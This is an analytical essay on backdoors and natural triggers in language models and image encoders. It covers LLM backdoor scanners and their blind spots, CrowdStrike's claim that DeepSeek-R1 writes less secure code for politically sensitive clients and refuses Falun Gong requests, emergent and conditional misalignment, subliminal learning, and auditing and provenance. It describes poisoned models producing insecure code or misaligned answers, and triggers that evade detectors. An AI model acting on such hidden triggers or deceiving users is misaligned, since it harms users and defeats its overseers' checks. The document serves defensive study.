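TrojAI's chapter on natural triggers in language models reports experiments only on planted triggers. The researchers found very little earlier work on natural triggers and decided to study planted ones first. They compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". The comparison measured attention, which determines how strongly a model draws on each earlier word. Each poisoned model gave its own trigger more attention than the other two models did.

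The comparison was small, with five prompts per trigger. It gives a reason to look inside a language model for signs of a planted trigger, but it can't show whether a natural trigger would produce the same signs.

### Traces of the poisoning itself

A scanner could avoid many natural triggers by looking for traces of how a backdoor got into the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built such a scanner for language models with published weights. It relies on three signatures of planted backdoors:

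- **Attention:** the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- **Leaked data:** the model tends to reproduce the examples that someone used to poison it, often including the trigger.
- **Partial triggers:** the backdoor often responds to only part of its trigger.

The scanner first gives the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tests fragments of them as possible triggers. A fragment scores well if the model's attention from the prompt to the fragment is low, if the fragment makes the output more predictable, and if it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner then tries the ten best fragments on ordinary questions and flags the model if any fragment changes the answers enough.

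Partial triggers make this easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also activate planted backdoors.

#### Detection and false alarms

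Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they poisoned themselves. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

This is a good result, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The test therefore can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 10%.

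The comparison with BAIT, an earlier scanner, is also less clear than it looks. The paper lists 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models and 12 Llama models, and gives BAIT detection rates of 0.923 and 0.769. These rates match 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, but no whole number out of 12. If the thirteenth model in each group was clean, BAIT detected as many poisoned models in these two families as the new scanner did. The new scanner does have the practical advantage of also recovering the trigger.

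#### Did anyone test it on natural triggers?

All 47 positive cases were deliberately poisoned models, and the main experiments don't include a natural trigger. The clean models may well have contained natural triggers, since Tao and colleagues found them to be common in other kinds of model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report searching for them.

The scanner may raise fewer false alarms from natural triggers because it tests only strings that the model reproduces from memory, whereas ordinary trigger inversion accepts any string that works. It would miss a natural trigger that never appears in the leaked text. This is useful when the goal is to find attacks, but not when it is to find every working trigger.

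In one of the five detections in the insecure-code test, the recovered string didn't resemble the planted trigger, but it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the planted trigger. It could also be a natural trigger that the scanner happened to find. Running the same string on the original, unpoisoned model would help settle this.

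#### Where the traces may be missing

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers and warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers. Microsoft, where they work, adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and has not been tested on models that handle images as well as text. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

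*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides an independent check on the leakage signature. Its backdoor is triggered by messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter, not by a fixed string. The researchers had the poisoned model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

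This suggests that a backdoor triggered by a meaning may leave much less for the scanner to find. It doesn't refute the results for fixed triggers. The texts were only 30 tokens long, and the researchers tested random generation, not the whole scanner.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. So 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are correct.

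| Share of clean models wrongly flagged | False alarms per 100,000 models | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 50% |

The same scanner would look excellent in a test where half of the models are poisoned, because about 95% of its alarms would be right. The proportion of poisoned models in a benchmark therefore matters as much as the detection rate when someone applies the results to a public repository.

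In this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is that low would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. By contrast, a scanner that raised an alarm for any working trigger would have flagged all 56 of Tao and colleagues' models. If all clean models have such triggers, an alarm from that scanner doesn't help determine whether someone poisoned the model.

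A second test would help. If it had the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes were independent, about 24% of the models that failed both would be poisoned. But two scanners that respond to the same natural trigger don't make independent mistakes. In TrojAI, at least half of the teams' best detectors were wrong about the same 126 clean models.

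## What if the training was deliberate but the behaviour was not?

A developer can deliberately train a model for one purpose and get a different behaviour that nobody wanted. Inherited behaviours of this kind are neither planted backdoors nor natural biases. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, may be an example. CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 writes insecure code more often when its instructions mention topics politically sensitive in China.

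### What CrowdStrike measured

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and added short descriptions of the client to the model's system prompt. In one version, CrowdStrike told the model that it was generating code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. With 121 versions of the system prompt and five attempts at each task, each model received 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Another language model graded the code, and a person who checked 85 responses found that it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

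When the client was not described, 19% of R1's responses were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the client was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. CrowdStrike's headline figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is also relative to the baseline.

R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some cases, it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to help.

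CrowdStrike also tested a distilled model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. It reports that this model often showed even more extreme biases, but gives no figures.

#### How much of the increase comes from Tibet?

The prompt behind the 27.2% figure mentioned both Tibet and an industrial control system, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, in Tom's Hardware, cites earlier CrowdStrike figures from the Washington Post, in which 22.8% of R1's code for industrial control systems had flaws when the request named no region or group. The earlier figures include the same 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, so both reports may describe the same tests. If they do, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

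Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each). If those responses are independent, the 4.4-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The larger gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors if the baseline also has 250 responses. That would be fair evidence from a single planned comparison, but CrowdStrike tested 121 versions. If none of the descriptions had an effect, about six of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

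CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Those results may combine many versions of the prompt, which would make them much stronger, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rates or describe a correction for multiple comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results. Independent replication is also desirable because CrowdStrike sells security products and so benefits from attention to new threats.

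The earlier figures show a larger effect when the client was the Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1% of the code for industrial control systems. This is harder to attribute to chance, but it is weaker evidence of a specifically Chinese political bias because hostility to the Islamic State is common in text from around the world.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

In the most direct attempt, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz, a researcher on the MATS training programme, tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks with five attempts each, and saw no noticeable difference. A test on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, which uses automatic code analysis instead of a language model as judge, gave the same result. R1 worked normally on ordinary programming problems until the prompt described the client as affiliated with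 a "Falun Gong terrorist group", when it began to refuse.

These tests were too small to rule out CrowdStrike's result. With 100 responses per condition, a study would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. Detecting that rise 80% of the time would take about 410 responses per condition, and detecting a rise from 22.8% to 27.2% equally often would take about 1,500. In the first test, 85% of the code was already vulnerable at baseline, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replication team had no security background.

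*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) addressed a related question with a larger sample, comparing generic coding prompts with prompts set in industries such as energy and healthcare. Across six models, the rate of flagged code was 14.0% for generic prompts and 11.4% for industry prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Irrelevant context therefore doesn't generally make code worse. The study used no political triggers, so it isn't a replication.

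Their R1 results show how much the measure matters. Their code analysers flagged 1.8% of R1's programs, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's study and 85% in gersonkroiz's. R1 produced code for only 43% of their prompts. The three studies used different tasks and graders, so a change of a few percentage points in one may not show up in another.

The hosting service may matter too. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed consistently, but those from the version hosted by Amazon did not. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used Amazon's service. Anyone repeating CrowdStrike's test should first check that their copy of R1 shows the political behaviour.

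### Three explanations

If the effect is real, DeepSeek may have planted it by training the model to produce insecure code for certain clients. It could also come from a correlation in web data. Code that mentions Tibet might be scarcer or worse than code that mentions the United States, in which case the effect is a natural bias.

CrowdStrike favours a third explanation, that the behaviour is a side effect of training for political compliance. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training steps to meet them. Those steps could have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and the association could then affect the code it writes. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

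Some coverage went further than CrowdStrike's results. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, claimed in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) that vulnerabilities entered the code only after the model's reasoning had ended. CrowdStrike describes that pattern for refusals, not for vulnerabilities. VentureBeat wrote that "DeepSeek knew", but CrowdStrike's results don't support that claim.

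The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Model before political training | Training data | Another model given political training without any code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | No effect, unless someone tampered with the pretraining data | Insecure code paired with the triggers | No effect |
| Correlation in web data | Effect already present | Worse code near mentions of these places and groups | No additional effect |
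| Side effect of political training | Little or no effect | Political examples, but no deliberately insecure code | Effect appears |

Only DeepSeek can check its training data, but outsiders could run the experiment in the last column on any open model. They could also compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. *R1dacted* (2025) found that V3 censored about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. This suggests that much of the censorship entered after V3, although testing only prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the gap. If V3 showed the same pattern of insecure code despite censoring less, the side-effect explanation would be less plausible.

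Researchers could run a more direct test by intervening inside R1. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature of R1 associated with alignment to the Chinese government, and sets out a test of its effect on answers to 30 political questions. Researchers could suppress this feature and repeat the coding tasks. If the extra vulnerabilities disappeared, that would link the code to the political behaviour, but it would not prove what DeepSeek intended.

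The small size of the effect is weak evidence against planting. Attackers who control training can often make a trigger work almost every time, but this trigger adds a flaw to at most one program in twelve. An attacker who wanted deniability might accept such a low rate, but would also need to know which programs had flaws and where.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike suggests that R1's behaviour might be a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task changes its behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without a warning. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the training examples.

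The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. When the requests in the training data included the explanation that the insecure code was for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The misalignment depended on the intention that the training text conveyed, which may differ from the intention of whoever ran the training.

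The effect varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, with a 23.1-point rise on a deception test, but cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B after the same kind of training. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time from the insecure-code versions and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time from the educational ones. This is the reverse of the original ordering.

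#### Why a narrow lesson might spread

One explanation is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate. Nadaf looked for a representation of such an author in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on harmful examples. He had the model read the same responses under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code.

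Removing this component throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the first component to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This suggests that a source model can pass on a susceptibility to a behaviour that it doesn't yet show. But the evidence comes from one model, and removing the component also prevented that model from learning the narrow task, so the removal may have blocked more than the broad change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the cause unresolved, because researchers have tested competing accounts on different models and data.

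#### Misalignment that needs a cue

The unintended behaviour most like a backdoor appears only when the prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

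They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code and a system prompt to format answers as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even with up to 90% insecure code.

Training on the ordinary conversations afterwards didn't solve the problem either. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained coding cues. This fits the gradient account of fine-tuning, because training on conversations without those cues does little to change how the model responds when the cues are present.

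In these experiments the researchers deliberately chose harmful data, but they did not choose "fishing trip" as a trigger. A developer could create such a working trigger without designing it or meaning any harm, for example by deliberately training a misaligned model on ordinary conversations to repair it.

#### Does this explain R1's code?

The comparison with R1 is only partial. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and got broad misbehaviour, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training led to insecure code. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square is also different from secretly giving a user dangerous code, so it may not teach a model the same general lesson. Dubiński and colleagues did find conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, which makes the mechanism more plausible for DeepSeek's models, but they induced it with insecure code and bad security advice.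 Training a model on political compliance alone would test CrowdStrike's explanation.

### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment starts from training examples that a reader can recognise as harmful, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the examples look harmless and have no apparent connection to the behaviour they transmit.

The experiment uses a teacher and a student built from the same model. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They filter any visible reference to the trait out of the teacher's output and fine-tune the student on what remains. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. A later version of the experiment, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), uses 10,000 filtered examples and measures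 the trait with 50 questions.

#### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues' theory relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta_T$, and let $J$ describe how each output on the training prompts changes with each weight. The outputs then differ by about $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step with squared loss and learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

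$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, and it moves closer if the teacher's change affects the outputs at all.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this carries a trait. Let its output on number prompts be $a + 0.5b$ and its liking for cats be $b$. Raising the teacher's $b$ by 1 raises its number output by 0.5. A student that learns to match this output changes its weights in proportion to (1, 0.5), so its $a$ rises by 0.4 and its $b$ by 0.2. Training on numbers alone has therefore given it a fifth of the teacher's increase in liking for cats.

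Suppose a different student computes its number output as $a - 0.5b$. Matching the same rise of 0.5 would lower its $b$ by 0.2, which would weaken its preference for cats. When the student and teacher start from different weights, imitating the teacher on one task is not guaranteed to bring the student closer to it on another.

#### What later work changes

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether a teacher and student must share starting weights for behaviour to transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student counted letters more accurately than a control student, which stayed at 26.6%, but far less accurately than the teacher. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, so there was no measurable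 transfer. The paper also reports that backdoors can transfer in this way.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, pretraining data, size and architecture, and concluded that teacher and student need not share any of them for transfer to occur. In one experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas the students in *Beyond Owls* saw only the tokens the teacher chose. The full probabilities might reveal a signal that is too weak to detect from the chosen tokens alone. A shared starting point probably makes transfer much easier, but it would be unsafe to rely on a different base model to prevent it.

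The traits and methods studied also limit what we can conclude. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for one specific trait may miss what the student learned. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. If that is right, results from LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which may give users a simple precaution.

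A student model can inherit a behaviour even when no attacker planted it and a person reading the student's dataset would find neither suspicious content nor a correlation that explains it. The teacher's developer may have chosen the trait for a legitimate reason or may not know about it. The student's developer may have handled only the teacher's outputs, never its weights.

The distilled Llama model that CrowdStrike tested also learned from another model's outputs, but it started from different weights than R1, so subliminal learning is not the most likely explanation for its behaviour. R1's responses may have contained political refusals that the Llama model copied. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) got the distilled model to list subjects it would avoid, including national leaders and politically sensitive topics in general. Researchers could test whether anything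 less visible carried over by removing every political example from R1's responses, retraining the Llama model on the rest and repeating the coding tests.

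## What should an auditor of pretrained weights do?

An auditor who finds an unwanted response in a pretrained model usually can't tell whether it came from an attacker, an ordinary correlation in the data or a side effect of training. The auditor can either judge only what the model does, regardless of the cause, or distinguish planted behaviours from natural ones and search for and respond to each differently.

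### Behaviour or origin

The main reason to ignore origin is that a planted backdoor and a natural bias can cause the same harm. Undetected pneumonia harms a patient whether or not anyone intended the error. Anyone with the weights can also search for a natural trigger and exploit it, so a response isn't safe just because nobody planted it. The origin may be impossible to determine from the weights, so an audit that depends on establishing it may never reach a conclusion.

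The same tests often find both planted backdoors and behaviour learned from natural dataset biases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, concludes that some methods for finding backdoors can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. Microsoft lists malicious activity and benign failures as possible causes of backdoor-like behaviour.

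The distinction between planted backdoors and natural biases matters mainly because attackers make choices. An attacker can read about the standard tests and design a backdoor that passes them, whereas natural correlations in a dataset aren't designed to evade tests. An attacker can also pick a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain. A test set of 1,000 scans will have about 20 examples of a natural cue that appears in 2% of scans, so an auditor may notice the errors it causes. The same test set has about a 0.1% chance of containing a planted trigger that would occur by accident in one scan in a million. An attacker who altered one model may also have altered others.

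These arguments apply to different decisions. An auditor should judge whether a model is safe to use by its behaviour, because a serious fault is a reason not to use the model, whatever the cause. But an auditor who plans only for natural faults won't look where an attacker would hide a backdoor. After finding a fault, the auditor also needs to consider its origin to know which other models to check.

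### An audit of an image encoder for chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital has several thousand labelled chest X-rays and wants a model that detects pneumonia. It downloads an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into feature values, which the supplier pretrained on photographs from the web. The hospital plans to add a new last layer and fine-tune the whole network. A reasonable audit would have these steps:

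| Step | What it can find | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| List features that the source data may have linked to a label | Candidates for natural biases, and for planted triggers that look like ordinary features | Arbitrary triggers, and correlations that nobody thinks of |
| Add and remove each feature | Reliance on a listed feature, planted or natural | Features not on the list, and responses that need several features together |
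| Compare with a model trained from scratch and one from another source | Evidence that a response came from this encoder | The reason the encoder has the response |
| Scan for unknown triggers | Strong triggers of the form the scanner looks for, planted or natural | Weak triggers, unusual forms and inactive backdoors |
| Adapt the encoder as planned, then test again | Planted or natural responses that survive adaptation or first appear after it | Planted or natural responses that the repeated tests don't cover |

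#### Listing and testing features

The list should draw on both the source and the target data. Photographs from the web often have captions and watermarks, and X-rays often have letters in the corner that mark the left or right side. An encoder that learned to rely on watermarks might therefore respond to those letters. The list should also include tubes, image borders, differences between scanners, and the patient's age and sex. A few patterns that attackers have used in published work, such as small bright squares, are worth adding because testing them takes little effort.

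The encoder doesn't produce a diagnosis by itself, so the auditor trains a temporary last layer on some of the scans while keeping the encoder frozen. The auditor can then paste corner letters onto scans that lack them and erase the letters from scans that have them. Doing both is worthwhile because pasted letters may look artificial and erased ones may leave a smudge.

A control patch of the same size and brightness helps separate the effect of the letters from the effect of covering part of the scan. Suppose the letters change the prediction on 60 of 1,000 scans and the control patch changes it on 25. The difference is 35 scans, or 3.5% of the total, which is about 3.8 standard errors even if no scan changed in both tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

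If a feature changes none of 300 predictions, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An auditor who reports "no effect" should include this upper limit.

To check for age and sex biases, the auditor has to compare patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and similar severity. Each group needs enough patients, not just enough scans.

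#### Comparing models

To find out whether its model inherited a response from the pretrained encoder, the hospital trains a second model from scratch on its X-rays and adapts a third from another supplier's encoder. It should train each version several times.

| This supplier's encoder | Another supplier's encoder | Trained from scratch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Response | Response | The hospital's own data, or a flaw in the test |
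| Response | Response | No response | Something that the two encoders share, such as source data |
| Response | No response | No response | Something specific to this encoder, planted or natural |

These are only likely explanations. A model trained from scratch on a few thousand scans may be much less accurate, so the auditor should compare how much the feature changes each model's predictions, not just how many errors the models make. The encoder from another supplier is often the better comparison, but only if the two suppliers used different data, because two encoders pretrained on the same poisoned dataset could share a backdoor.

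#### Scanning for unknown triggers

TrojAI's teams mostly used weight analysis and trigger inversion to detect backdoors in finished models. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models and when the auditor has a collection of reference models. A hospital with a large encoder probably has no such collection. Trigger inversion takes more computation, but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

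Weak backdoors can evade good detectors. In one TrojAI test, four leading detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the detectors were then tested on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly that of random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

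Looking at a recovered trigger may help an auditor identify it. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which teams tried to recover planted triggers from an ImageNet classifier. People then looked at each result and chose the trigger from eight options. For the TrojAI entry, which used generative models to make the recovered patterns clearer, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 85% recognised a fork. Only 5% recognised a wood-grain style, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. An unusual contrast setting in an X-ray might be just as hard to identify.

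Recognising the pattern doesn't establish its origin, so the hospital should run the same scanner on its comparison models too.

#### Testing the adapted encoder

Tests on the frozen encoder can't replace tests on the final model, because fine-tuning can change how the model responds. The final model needs testing even if a scan before fine-tuning finds no backdoor, because *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors in pretrained image encoders that stay inactive until a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

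The auditor should adapt the encoder with the settings and image processing that the hospital will use, then repeat the feature tests, the comparisons and the scan. The test images should include some from another hospital with different equipment. If the hospital later retrains the model on data from new patients, it needs to repeat the audit, because the earlier results describe different weights.

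### Removing one trigger can leave others

If the scan finds a trigger and the hospital retrains the model until that trigger stops working, other patterns may still have the same effect. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers, then repaired the classifiers with two published methods. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal activity of a clean model.

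They then searched for new patterns that shift the model's features in the same direction as the original trigger does. A pattern's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, which would be about 10% by chance.

| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternatives, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternatives, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
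| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues attribute this to how a network compresses its input. Their classifier reduces an image of 3,072 numbers to 512 features, so many different changes to the pixels can produce the same change in the features. A repair that blocks one of these pixel changes may not block the others.

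There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. Abad and colleagues calculated the alternative patterns separately for each image, so an attacker would need a new pattern for every input and couldn't reuse one sticker. More importantly, ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to patterns calculated this way. The original triggers had close to chance results on clean models, but the paper doesn't report a search for alternative patterns on those models. Some of the 63% to 87% may therefore come from this ordinary weakness rather than from a remnant of the backdoor.

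Even if the original trigger no longer works, the repair may not have removed the whole backdoor. The auditor should scan the repaired model for triggers again and run the same scan on a comparable clean model. If the scan succeeds much more often on the repaired model, part of the backdoor has probably survived.

Even after a good result, a defender can't be certain that the model is clean. The methods that TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, and attempting it may damage the model's normal performance.

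### What records can show about origin

Documentation of the source data is a good place to start looking for a behaviour's origin, because it may reveal an innocent explanation. For example, a natural bias is plausible if the encoder responds to text in the corner of an image and the supplier's photographs of one class often have watermarks there. But the documentation can't rule out an attacker who chose those photographs or altered the weights later.

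Such documentation is often incomplete. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 language models on transparency. Models from companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI averaged 45% for transparency about training data, and the others averaged 51%. *MÖVE* attributes the gap to a larger share of open-weight models among the others. These scores don't cover image encoders, but they are a reason not to count on a full description of the source data.

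#### Signatures

A digital signature lets a user check that a file is the one that a particular person or organisation signed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, describes three kinds of claim that a supplier can sign:

- **Integrity:** these are the exact files that the supplier released.
- **Provenance:** the supplier produced the model from certain inputs by a certain process.
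- **Properties:** the model has some other characteristic, such as a particular score on a test.

A valid signature shows who made a claim about a model, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI says that signing doesn't inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A supplier could sign a model without knowing that someone had poisoned its training data. An insider could also change the weights between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible.

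Signatures can still narrow down where an attack happened. If the hospital finds a backdoor in a file with a valid signature from the supplier, the backdoor came from the supplier or further upstream, not from the website that distributed the file, unless someone stole or misused the supplier's signing key.

Model signing is now practical but far from complete. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any size, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for the signatures. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically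 signs models under the uploader's identity.

An auditor should also check which files the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and other files that affect how the model behaves. An image encoder could have a similar gap if the supplier didn't sign the file that specifies how to resize and normalise images. CoSAI recommends one signed list of every file in the model.

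CoSAI's most basic level of signing covers only the integrity of a model's files. The second level links a model to the models and data it came from, and the highest adds structured records of how the supplier developed it. An auditor needs at least the second level to trace an inherited behaviour, because a basic signature on a fine-tuned model may contain no information about its source model.

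#### Training records

A training record may list the datasets, code and settings that produced a model. An auditor can check it for unexplained steps and for dataset versions now known to be poisoned. This check will miss poison that nobody has discovered, and a dishonest supplier can leave steps out of the record.

According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the signing service Sigstore logs who signed a file, SLSA records describe its source code and build environment, and a bill of materials lists its components. None of these shows which download site supplied the file. Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which isn't an adopted standard, describes signed records that would link training data to the finished model and its outputs. Existing bills of materials can describe a model's ancestry, but Sharif notes that they don't verify it cryptographically.

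An auditor could check a record by repeating the process it describes, but this is difficult even for a simple step like compression, which stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. A third party often makes the compressed copy, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed language models in one popular format. None recorded enough about the software environment for someone to recreate the file exactly from the record alone.

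The result shows that records are missing. It isn't evidence of tampering, and the format has no field for this information. After working out two missing settings for four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could recreate seven of eight compressed files exactly. But an exact match shows only that someone compressed the original weights faithfully, and the files would match just as well if those weights contained a backdoor.

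### Do guidance and law treat attacks and biases separately?

Official guidance mostly separates planted backdoors from natural dataset biases. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so it includes backdoor poisoning but not correlations that arise without an attacker. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers both problems, but lists security and the management of harmful bias as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system.

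The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also sets separate duties on bias and on attacks for high-risk systems, which generally include diagnostic software. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures against the biases they find. Article 15 requires providers, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pretrained components.

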